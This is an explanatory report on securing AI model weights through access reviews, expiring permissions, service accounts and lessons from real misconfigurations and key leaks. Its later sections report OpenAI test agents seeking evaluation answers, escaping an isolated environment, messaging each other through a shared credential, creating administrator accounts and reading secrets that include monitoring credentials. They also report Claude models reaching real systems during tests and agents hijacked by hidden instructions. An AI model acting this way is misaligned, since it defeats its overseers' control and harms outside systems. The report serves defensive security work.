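The 22.8 percent is an estimate by ten people in Germany, mostly consultants, whom the researchers found through personal and professional contacts. Baumer and Kern, two of the paper's authors, worked for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews, and Kern also worked on the earlier case study. Such a company benefits if customers believe they have many excess permissions that ordinary reviews miss. The estimate is also much lower than the 82 percent in the model above. For the model to produce 22.8 percent with administrators still removing 3 percent a month, the team would have to need each permission for about 26 months instead of six. Alternatively, administrators would have to remove about 13 percent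 a month.

A removal rate of 1.2 percent is very low. If the team in the model had one such review a year and no other removals, its total would keep rising toward 120/0.012, or 10,000 permissions. Quarterly reviews would lower the limit to 2,500. Getting near either limit would take decades, so in practice the total would keep growing.

Baumer and colleagues suggest several reasons why reviewers confirm so many permissions. Reviewers who wrongly revoke a permission soon hear from an angry colleague and are solely to blame, while those who wrongly confirm one hear nothing and share the blame with everyone who confirmed it before. People also tend to keep an existing arrangement when they are unsure.

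Reviewers are often unsure what to decide, because the screen may show them hundreds of permissions with names that mean nothing to anyone outside the IT department. Large organisations may have more than 100,000 permissions to review, divided among hundreds of managers whose main work is something else. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a company that made reviewers write a note on each permission, and one reviewer filled every note with question marks. Another specialist said some colleagues set up email filters for the review reminders and never looked at them again.

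More frequent reviews may not help if people ignore them. An administrator in the study by Bauer and colleagues sent managers a monthly list of who had access to their areas. Two of the recipients, who were also interviewed, went through the lists only once or twice a year, even though their organisation took security very seriously and they occasionally found people who should not have been on the lists.

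### Can better software fix the reviews?

Two experiments tested whether changing what reviewers see improves their decisions. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov reported the first in *To authorize or not authorize* (2014). It grew out of a wider project that, according to Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, included a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. From the interviews, the researchers concluded that reviewers need to know each user's job and access history as well as their current permissions.

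Researchers designed a new review screen, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in an experiment with 340 participants. People using AuthzMap were more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. Overall, the new screen saved time but did little to improve decisions.

Baumer and colleagues ran the second experiment, using Nexis's own software. They asked 102 participants from a university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to act as the head of a fictional marketing department. Each person received a one-page description of the department's three teams and reviewed 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The software preselected "accept" for every permission for one group of participants, "reject" for another, and nothing for the third.

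| Starting selection | Average time | Permissions revoked, out of 160 | Excessive share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0 percent |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8 percent |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9 percent |

When "reject" was preselected, people revoked more permissions, including more that employees needed. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Preselecting an answer mainly saved time and made the work less frustrating.

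The experiment's participants revoked over 40 percent of the permissions, compared with 1.2 percent in the case study of a real company. Part of the gap must come from the permissions themselves, since half of those in the experiment were excessive. But the participants also had a page listing who needed what, and no real colleague would lose access because of their decisions. This suggests that missing information and awkward consequences hold ordinary reviewers back more than any inability to do the task, though comparing one experiment with one company cannot show how much each factor contributes.

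Even under these favourable conditions, about a fifth of the permissions that people kept were excessive. Two participants gave all 160 permissions the same answer, which the software had already selected for them. The six people who finished in six minutes or less were noticeably less accurate than the rest, though time and accuracy were not significantly linked across all participants. The researchers suggest that a company could ask a second person to check unusually fast reviews.

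### Making a review worth doing

Access reviews can catch unneeded permissions that links to personnel records miss. Personnel systems record when someone joins, moves or leaves, but not when an engineer finishes debugging a model, so a person has to judge whether the engineer still needs the permission. The experiments suggest that people can make this judgement fairly well if they have the right information and few enough decisions to make.

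The most direct way to reduce reviewers' work is to set an end date when granting each permission. If every grant in the model expired after six months, the team would hold 60 permissions, however careless its reviewers were. With a 12-month limit, it would hold 120. Anyone who wants to keep access must then ask to renew it, and that person has a reason to act and usually knows whether the work is finished. Just-in-time access shortens the limit to hours.

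One of the administrators interviewed by Bauer and colleagues entered a start and end date for each temporary staff member's access. He said this worked well, although now and then a manager forgot to tell him about a change of plan and someone lost access too early. A developer that set end dates on access to weights would need a fast way to correct such mistakes, especially for the people who keep a training run going. Renewal also has to require some thought, because people who can extend all their permissions with one click will probably do so.

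Usage logs can help reviewers assess permissions that have no end date. If the logs show that someone last opened a checkpoint folder seven months ago, the reviewer has a specific reason to ask whether that person still needs access. This should work especially well for weights, because few people have to open the files themselves. But an unused permission may still be needed, because some permissions exist for emergencies. A laboratory manager in the study by Bauer and colleagues wanted access that people could use only in an emergency and that would alert him at once. Frequent use doesn't prove a need either, since an employee copying files without authorisation will also appear in the logs as an active user.

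Reviews should also be small. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, people who started with nothing selected spent about ten seconds on each permission. A research lead checking eight names on one checkpoint folder can spend several minutes on each and probably knows all eight people. The developer could easily repeat such a review every month and review the company's thousands of harmless permissions less often.

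Baumer and colleagues suggest that companies could limit some reviews to new or changed permissions. This would save a lot of work but would miss much of the permission creep, because a permission can become excessive without changing. For example, the three researchers who left the hypothetical team in the first half of the year had the same permission in June as in January. A developer that adopts this shortcut should therefore also review all of a person's permissions whenever that person changes roles.

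The accuracy of a real review is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the correct answers. Baumer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own performance matched their actual accuracy fairly well, so asking reviewers how confident they feel is an easy first check. A developer could also add a few permissions that clearly should be removed to test accounts with no real access, then count how many the reviewers confirm.

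None of this helps if the reviewer's list leaves out people who have access. In the earlier example with 283 readers, a review of the researchers' group would miss the 200 engineers who get in through a service account. Automated checks can produce the full list, and the reviewer can then decide who on it still needs access.

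## How one wrong setting opens restricted material

Access reviews deal with previously approved permissions, but a misconfiguration gives people access that nobody approved. One of the best-documented cases happened at the US Department of Homeland Security in 2023.

### An intelligence library opens to everyone

The Department of Homeland Security uses the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) to share sensitive but unclassified material with other agencies, state and local governments, foreign partners and private companies. One section, HSIN-Intel, holds intelligence reports. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis manages it and admits only vetted intelligence professionals from government agencies. The office's oversight officer later investigated what went wrong, and *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024) includes the findings.

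On 15 March 2023, a contract developer with no HSIN experience cleared a warning banner about permissions by changing a setting they did not fully understand. The change also switched HSIN-Intel from a limited group to an "everyone" group, so all HSIN users could open its library of reports. The developer and a federal supervisor told investigators that unfamiliar systems are hard to work on and that fixing faults in them involves trial and error.

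The library stayed open for eight weeks. On 9 May, people assessing how customers used the service found unauthorized readers, though they were not looking for security problems. Technicians corrected the setting on 11 May.

By then unauthorised users had opened 439 reports a total of 1,525 times.

| Type of user | Views | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| State and local government | 524 | 34 percent |
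| Private sector | 518 | 34 percent |
| Federal government | 437 | 29 percent |
| Non-US citizens | 46 | 3 percent |

These users had limited "visitor" access and could not download or save anything. Most of the federal, state and local officials could have applied for access in the normal way. The oversight officer thought many of the others might also have been entitled to the intelligence through other parts of HSIN. But the department had not checked any of this before the users read the reports, and the officer concluded that the error broke the office's rules on sharing intelligence.

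Working out the damage took much longer than fixing the setting. In July the department's privacy office said the impact was low, but the oversight officer realised that the privacy office had not looked at any of the reports. It had assumed that only the personal details of HSIN account holders were at stake. The oversight officer's staff then reviewed all 439 reports and found 29 with information about US persons, a legal category that includes companies and groups. Thirteen of the 29 reports named individuals. One included a law enforcement officer's home address and phone numbers, and personal details of their relatives.

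Twelve reports that named people lacked the label for personal information, so the staff could not rely on the labels. An AI developer could have similar trouble after a checkpoint folder had been open for two months. Staff might learn from the logs which files someone had read, but they would still have to work out which of those files came from late in training and which had no safeguards.

### Fixing an error by widening access

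The HSIN developer's mistake follows a common pattern. Somebody sees a permissions error, changes settings until it goes away, and stops there. They then know that the right person can get in, but not whether everyone else is still kept out. A very broad permission clears almost any such error, so it tempts anyone who is in a hurry and doesn't know the exact cause.

In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied 486 real access-denied cases, including some from public question-and-answer sites, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 38.1 percent of the cases, the administrator solved the problem by granting too much access, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023). That is about 185 cases if the percentage applies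 to the whole sample.

People tend to ask for help online when they are stuck, so the sample probably contains a higher proportion of hard cases than an administrator's ordinary work. The true share for everyday errors may therefore be lower. It is also rarely clear from forum posts whether anyone later misused the extra access.

Xu and colleagues found that many of the bad fixes came from trial and error, which they blamed largely on error messages that give too little information. Shen and colleagues checked five widely used server programs and found that, under the default settings, between 14 and 65 percent of the places where a program denies access leave no message in the log. Other messages are too vague to help. In one case a user could not download a file, and the log showed only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several changes, some of which gave more people access,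 but the cause was a setting that blocked certain file names.

The same researchers built a tool that adds the missing details to such messages and tested it on 32 administrators with six real problems. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages.

A second experiment, in *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), gave 20 professionals and graduate students five problems each. They solved some with a program that suggests narrow fixes and lists who else would gain access from each. The share of insecure fixes was 44 percent without the program and 2 percent with it. In one problem, a student volunteer could not open this year's admissions files. Four people working without the program added the student to the admissions officers' group, which could also read financial records, and two others gave every student access.

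In both experiments the researchers tested their own tools on a handful of problems, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use. One participant ignored the list of consequences and made an insecure fix. Still, the results suggest that many administrators grant too much access more because they can't see what a change will do than because they don't care. The HSIN developer might have stopped if the screen had shown that the change would let in every user of the network.

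Advice from other people can make matters worse. Shen and colleagues describe a question about the Apache web server whose most popular answer was to turn off the server's access control completely. Access control has remained difficult since 2017. Busch and colleagues examined 316 posts about securing computer systems and found that access control was among the hardest parts. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) analysed about 251,900 posts on cloud security and privacy and found that access control caused trouble in nearly every use of the cloud.

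### Files that are public unless somebody hides them

A setting can also be wrong because nobody changed the default. In March 2026, a person with some technical knowledge could list and download close to 3,000 unpublished files, without logging in, from the content management system Anthropic used to publish its website. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Anthropic meant its drafts to stay private until publication, but staff had apparently forgotten to change the setting on some of them.

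Many of the files were discarded banners and logos, so the exposure was less serious than the total suggests. But one was a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026), the draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Another file gave details of a private retreat for the heads of European companies.

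Two outside security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, separately found and reviewed the documents. Anthropic blocked access to the files on 26 March, after *Fortune* alerted the company. It blamed "human error" and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

If files are public by default, staff have to remember to change the setting for every private file. If they upload 3,000 private files and remember 99 percent of the time, thirty will still be public, and nobody inside the company has any reason to notice. If files were private by default, forgetting to make a picture public would leave it missing from a web page, and somebody would soon complain.

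Companies also have less reason than before to hope that nobody will look for exposed files. Nolan points out that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can write programs that search for these files and pick out patterns in their names.

### A link that opened a whole storage account

Microsoft's AI researchers made a different mistake when they published some image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading them from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives access to whoever has it. The person who creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder can do with them and when it expires.

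Microsoft AI researchers needed a link that let people read a few model files, but the one they published gave full control over the whole storage account. In *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the cloud security company Wiz reports finding 38 terabytes of private data in the account, as much as 19 uncompressed copies of a trillion-weight model would take up. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which held passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

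The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was set to expire on 5 October 2021, which would have ended the exposure after about 15 months. On 6 October, somebody changed the expiry date to 2051. An expiry date gives little protection if the holder can extend it by 30 years. Microsoft now recommends that these links expire within an hour.

Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data had been exposed, and that its own scanner had already found the link but the finding had been wrongly marked as a false alarm.

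An administrator who checked the storage account would have seen that it was private. Wiz explains that users create this kind of token on their own computers, so the cloud service keeps no record of its creation. Logs can show that a token was used only if the account's owner has turned on logging, which costs extra. To cancel one token, the owner must replace the key that signed it, which cancels every other token signed with that key. Wiz sells tools for finding such links and so benefits from alarm about them, but Microsoft also advises customers to monitor the links and plan how to revoke them.

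Full control also meant that anyone with the link could replace the models. The files were in a format that can run hidden code when opened, so an attacker could have used them to break into the computers of people who downloaded the models. Neither company reported that anyone had done this.

In the access graph described earlier, a link like this needs its own node, labelled "anyone who has the link", because a count of named employees and service accounts would miss everyone who used it.

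### Read-only access that was not read-only

Sometimes a person who should have access to a system is given the wrong level of access. This happened in February 2025 at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the US Treasury that makes most of the federal government's payments. Marko Elez worked there for the Treasury's team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative to cut spending. The bureau agreed to let him view several payment systems but not change them.

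The bureau took unusual precautions. In *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, Gioeli (2025), a senior official there, told a federal court that Elez could connect only through a laptop on which the bureau logged his activity. The laptop blocked USB drives and online storage and raised an alert if he tried to send out certain kinds of sensitive data. Gioeli said staff had also planned for insider risk.

On 5 February, staff set up Elez's access to the database of the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to certify payments. They mistakenly let him change data as well as read it. The bureau discovered the error the next morning and corrected it. According to the logs, he had entered the database once, during a supervised online session, and had changed nothing. Gioeli believed that Elez never knew he had the extra permission. Elez resigned on the day the bureau found the error.

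Gioeli wrote five days later, while the bureau was still examining the logs, but later audits supported the main points. Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) attributed the setting to human error and confirmed that Elez had not used it. MeriTalk reports that the Government Accountability Office also found no evidence of changes to the data, although the permission would have let Elez create, alter and delete records.

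Elez's approved access caused more trouble than the write permission, which attracted much of the attention. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the bureau's software failed to stop an employee from sending personal information to another agency. According to the senators' *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026), the information was unencrypted and concerned more than 350 people. The bureau had also granted access to its systems without first having Elez agree to its user rules.

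A second member of the team had no account on the payment systems. He watched over the shoulders of staff who had one and could ask them for any data he wanted. The senators say the bureau could not list what he saw. Its logs recorded which account opened a file but could not record who else was looking at the screen.

A program that compared the database's settings with the access the bureau had planned for Elez, and raised an alert as soon as they differed, might have caught the wrong setting even sooner. The bureau had a spreadsheet of the planned access as of 1 February, and emptywheel's *The List of Rules Marko Elez Didn't Sign* notes that the spreadsheet did not include the write permission.

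### Why one error lasted a day and another three years

The four errors lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Case | How long the access was open | Who found it | What the logs could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's intelligence library | 57 days | Staff studying customer use | Views of each report, by type of user |
| Anthropic's content system | Not disclosed | Outside researchers and *Fortune* | Not disclosed |
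| Microsoft's storage link | 35 months | Wiz | Use of the link, if logging was on |
| Treasury's payment database | About a day | The bureau | One supervised session, with no changes |

The Treasury bureau found its error quickly because it was already watching one person closely. No company can supervise every employee that closely, but an AI developer could do it for the few people with direct access to its weights. Homeland Security's usage records contained evidence of the problem from the first unauthorised view, but nobody found it until someone checked them.

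Four cases are too few to show how long such errors usually last. They are also cases that somebody discovered and made public, so they leave out any wrong setting that is still in place or that a company fixed quietly.

### Which of these mistakes could expose frontier weights

None of the four cases exposed the weights of a frontier model. Microsoft had meant to publish the models it shared, and Anthropic said its AI systems were not involved. The two government systems held no frontier models. But similar mistakes could expose weights, and some are more likely to do so than others.

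An over-broad link is probably the most dangerous wrong setting, because it can let in people outside the company who don't have an account. AI researchers often share model files, and the Microsoft link began as an ordinary attempt to share them. Such a link could expose frontier weights only if they were in the same storage account as something the developer wanted to share. A developer can remove most of this risk by keeping the weights in a separate account where nobody can create such links.

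Weights seem most likely to become exposed inside a company when someone widens access to clear an error. If a training program can't read its checkpoints, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle until somebody fixes the problem. The engineer on call will be under great pressure, and could probably get the program running again by giving every employee or every service account permission to read the checkpoint folder. An outsider would still need to take over one of those accounts, but would have far more to choose from.

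The HSIN users could read reports without downloading them, which is impossible with weight files. But a developer can let most staff only run the model, which doesn't give them the weights. This is stronger protection than a view-only library offers, because anyone who views a report learns what is in it.

An internal storage system that opens every new folder to all engineers by default is a greater danger to weights than the kind of public default that exposed Anthropic's drafts. A developer has little reason to put weights in a website's content system, but a researcher who saves a temporary checkpoint in one of those folders would share it with hundreds of colleagues without changing any settings.

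A small mistake in setting someone's level of access could expose weights to theft or tampering. If an outside tester who should only be able to run a model is also given permission to read its files, the tester can copy the weights. If a researcher who should only have read access also gets write access, as Elez briefly did, the researcher can alter the weights. Checking the names on the developer's access list would not reveal either mistake, because both people are supposed to have some access.

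A wrong setting can also supply one step in a longer attack, as the single sign-on fault did when Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code.

Even the Treasury bureau's fast response would be too slow to prevent a theft of weights. A trillion-weight model compressed to half a terabyte takes about 67 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. The full two-terabyte version takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. If the developer does not limit how much data can leave its network, a thief who gets access in the evening can have a complete copy before anyone checks the settings the next morning.

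## Shared credentials, service accounts and AI agents

Most of the identities in an AI developer's access system belong to programs rather than employees, because most of the work on a model happens while nobody is logged in. During a training run, separate programs fetch the data, start the run on thousands of chips, save checkpoints and restart the run when a chip fails. Others test the checkpoints and load the finished model onto servers.

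Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees runs 300 such programs, each with separate copies for research, testing and live use. Giving every copy its own service account would take 900 accounts. If the developer also runs 5,000 jobs a day and gives each its own identity, program identities outnumber employees several times over. Letting many jobs share an account is much less work.

### How a job gets its permissions

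A training or evaluation job usually gets access to files in five steps:

1. An engineer submits the job, which consists of some code and a description of the machines it needs.
2. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, checks that the engineer may run jobs in that project.
3. The scheduler starts the job under a service account.
4. The job obtains a credential for that account, either from a file or from a service on its machine.
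5. The job presents the credential to the storage system, which checks what the account may do.

The engineer's own permissions matter only in step 2. After that, the storage system checks only the service account's permissions, which is how 200 engineers in the earlier example could reach weights they had no permission to read.

The credential in step 4 may be a long-lived key, which works until somebody revokes it. People tend to copy such keys from one job's settings to the next. Alternatively, the system can issue each job its own short-lived token, which expires after perhaps an hour.

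When several kinds of job share an account, it needs every permission that any of them needs.

| Job | Permissions it needs | Extra permissions from the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Read and write training data | Read and write checkpoints |
| Training | Read training data; read and write checkpoints | Write training data |
| Evaluation | Read checkpoints | Read and write training data; write checkpoints |

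Each of the three jobs gets all four of the shared account's permissions, which makes twelve in total, but together they need only six. An access review probably won't catch this, because at least one job uses each permission every day. To find the excess, a reviewer would have to know which job uses which permission, and they can't learn that from a log that records only the account's name.

The same gap in the log makes incidents harder to investigate. If 200 jobs share an account and one copies a checkpoint it shouldn't, investigators have to work out which job did it from times and machine addresses. They may also hesitate to cancel the credential, because that would stop the other 199 jobs too, possibly including an expensive training run.

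Sharing a long-lived key also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each job keeps the key in its own settings file, and each file has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any month. One file has about a 1.2 percent chance of leaking within a year. With 200 files, the chance that at least one leaks is about 91 percent, and whoever finds the key gets the permissions of all 200 jobs. The monthly figure is illustrative, and the calculation treats leaks as independent, which real leaks are not. A token that expires in an hour would usually be useless by the time anyone found it.

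### Excess permissions in Google's Vertex AI

Companies use Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, to train and run their own models. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, from November 2024, shows how Vertex AI's service accounts could expose those models. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, and it ran the tests in its own project.

In the first test, the researchers started with permission to create a training job. The job ran under a service account that could, by default, read, change and delete everything in the project's file storage. Since the researchers had written the job's code, they could use all of that access.

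For the second test, they deployed a model with hidden code in it, as a data scientist might do by accident after downloading a model from a public site. The service account that ran the model had read-only permissions, but these were enough to copy every other deployed model in the project. The account could also copy adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's control panel had disabled the export button for these models, but the service account could still copy them.

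Google fixed both flaws. The second test did not expose a complete large language model, because an adapter works only with its base model, and the researchers did not report copying the base model. But if a frontier developer let the account that serves one model read all the others, the same kind of attack could expose complete sets of weights.

In a 2026 follow-up, Unit 42 tested the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that a deployed agent's default account could read all the file storage in the customer's project and download restricted software from one of Google's own projects. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts its agents use, and advises customers to give each agent a dedicated account with only the permissions it needs. Customers must then work out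 those permissions, and a team in a hurry may prefer the default because it already works.

### Keys left in public code

A key is a short piece of text, and engineers sometimes publish one by accident with their code. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such leaks, scanned 1.94 billion public code changes on GitHub. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), its report, counts 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. The code came from all kinds of GitHub users, so many of these keys probably belonged to customers of AI companies rather than to the companies themselves.

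GitGuardian found 28.6 million new leaked credentials across all services, an increase of 34 percent. Public code changes rose by 43 percent over the same period, so leaks per change fell by about 6 percent. Leaks of AI credentials, however, grew much faster than code changes.

Code written with AI tools seems to leak credentials more often. According to daily.dev's summary of the figures, 3.2 percent of changes made with Claude Code contained a credential, compared with 1.5 percent of changes overall. Companies are also slow to revoke leaked credentials. Of the valid credentials that leaked in 2022, 64 percent still had not been revoked in 2026.

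Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz found verified leaks at 65 percent of them. It searched deleted copies of code and employees' personal projects as well as the companies' official pages, and one company had a leak even though it had published no code of its own.

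Most of these leaks probably had nothing to do with weights, but one company's token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing model files. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no response. Wiz sells security software and deliberately searched places ordinary scanners miss. The 65 percent also counts any company with even one verified leak, however minor.

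Elon Musk's AI company xAI had two such leaks in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that an employee published a key that could be used to query at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some were unreleased, and some had apparently been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Anyone who used the key would have appeared to xAI's systems as the employee.

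Marko Elez, the DOGE employee who had briefly held the wrong permission at the Treasury, published another key that July. It gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub soon after a security consultant warned him, but the consultant told KrebsOnSecurity that the key still worked, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it.

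The reports on both xAI keys describe people being able to send requests to the models, not download their weights.

### OpenAI's agents and the package service

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents went looking for the test's answers. OpenAI published a technical report that August describing what they could reach.

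Jobs in this environment got their software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. By design, many research jobs shared an Artifactory credential that let them save files as well as fetch them. Agents in supposedly separate jobs could therefore leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. The agents then extended their access by exploiting software flaws, collecting credentials and sharing what they found.

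| Date in 2026 | Access the agents gained | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Administrator rights on the package service | Had not yet noticed |
| 27 June | No new access reported | Investigated an alert but let the tests continue |
| 5–7 July | Lost access when the service went offline | Rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | The internet, parts of Hugging Face and administrator rights on the rebuilt service | Did not yet know |
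| 19 July | Administrator rights over a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud, and tokens for its secrets and identity systems | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | None reported | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created |

OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to the right evaluation. They saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop. The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days. OpenAI discovered how far the agents had got only after their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage.

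OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that the company thought it had solved the problem and resumed training. But agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The next day, the rebuilt service issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Anonymous tokens make actions even harder to trace than a shared credential does, since a shared credential at least narrows the search to the jobs that have it.

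At Hugging Face, the agents benefited from the kind of leak that GitGuardian and Wiz count. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Later, an agent used one worker machine's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access to several clusters.

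On 19 July, agents in a separate test using a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left where anyone on the package service could read it. The later agents could use it to make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so cancelling one credential would not have kept them out. That day they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

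OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. At the download speeds discussed earlier, that is long enough to copy a full set of weights, unless an egress limit prevents it. OpenAI did not report that the agents had copied any weights.

With separate credentials, OpenAI could have seen more easily which jobs were misusing the package service and cut them off individually. But the software flaws would have remained, and the agents got back in after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential. A bigger weakness was probably that an intruder on the package service could reach the secrets store. A service that distributes software is more sensitive than it may look when almost every research job connects to it.

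The 22 administrator accounts would be hard to find in a review based on personnel records, because no employee had joined, moved or left. They would stand out if the developer required every service account to have a named human owner, since these had none.

OpenAI also had to find the weights of the models involved. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the main model's family, but on 29 July it discovered another, little-used checkpoint and shut it down. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. A developer that keeps a complete list of its checkpoints could do this much faster.

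OpenAI wrote this account, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. The conditions were unusual because the agents were very good at hacking and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. But the normal research environment included the shared credential and the paths from the package service to more sensitive systems.

### The employees' warnings

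Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a September *New York Times* story, says the *Times* saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

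*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises the same story in Chinese and includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some AI development.

The emails were about monitoring, and better monitoring might have revealed the agents' activity earlier. But it might not have stopped them, because OpenAI got an alert on 27 June and its staff let the tests continue.

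Other employees had complained about how much their colleagues could see. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

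### When an agent has its user's permissions

Many employees now give tasks to AI agents that use the employees' own logins. The agent can reach only what the employee could already reach, so the access graph doesn't change. But most employees use a small part of their access and have forgotten or never knew about much of the rest. An agent can search all of it during an ordinary task.

Until recently, the size of a developer's systems gave it some protection. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's shared repository was so complicated that it may have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. AI tools can also help a malicious employee find documents without knowing where they are stored. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for staff to find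 internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

Agents can also find dangerous combinations of permissions. The team in the earlier model of privilege creep held 333 permissions but needed only 60. There are 55,278 pairs among 333 permissions and 1,770 among 60, so removing the excess would eliminate about 97 percent of the pairs. Most pairs are harmless, but a few are dangerous, such as permission to read weights combined with permission to edit the logs. No manager could check 55,000 pairs to find them, but an agent could try a great many. OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions in ways that people miss when they assess each one separately, and it is working towards having its own models test its systems continuously.

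Attackers may also gain control of an employee's agent. They can hide instructions in a web page or document, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Attackers can also take over the account the employee uses to access the agent, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI. In either case, if logs record only the login, the agent's actions will appear to be the employee's.

Giving the agent its own account would solve the attribution problem. But if the account has broad permissions, as the default account in Vertex AI did, people who can instruct the agent may be able to use it to access files they cannot open themselves.

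A safer rule is to give the agent a permission only if its user has that permission and the task requires it. Suppose a researcher who can read both weights and test results asks an agent to draw a chart of the results. The agent could open the results but not the weights, even if it encountered a hidden instruction to copy the weights.

Somebody has to decide which permissions each task requires, often before anyone knows how the agent will carry it out. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more. Its user may start approving the requests without reading them, as some managers already do in access reviews.

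## Access held by contractors, partners and cloud providers

An AI developer also gives access to people it does not employ. Outside evaluators test its models, contractors rate the models' answers, selected customers try new models early, and cloud companies run many of the machines. The developer usually grants access to a company, and the company decides who on its staff can use it. That company may appear in the developer's access graph as one identity with one key, even if hundreds of people can use the key.

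| Partner | What its staff can usually reach | Who controls their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Use of the model, often with safeguards off; sometimes a view of its internals | The developer issues the key; the evaluator decides which staff use it |
| Data contractors | Use of the model through a rating platform | The developer runs the platform; an outside firm hires and vets the people |
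| Early customers | Use of the model; occasionally a copy of the weights | The customer |
| Cloud providers | The machines that hold the weights | The cloud provider, for its own staff |

The developer can cancel a key it issued to a partner, but a cloud technician may have no account with the developer that it could cancel.

### Evaluators and data contractors

Evaluators often need a model without its safeguards to find out what it could do if misused, and they tend to run their tests on systems that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during such tests. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. A review of Anthropic's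 own permissions would not have found that misconfiguration. Cutting off evaluators' access is a poor answer because it would prevent them from checking the models independently.

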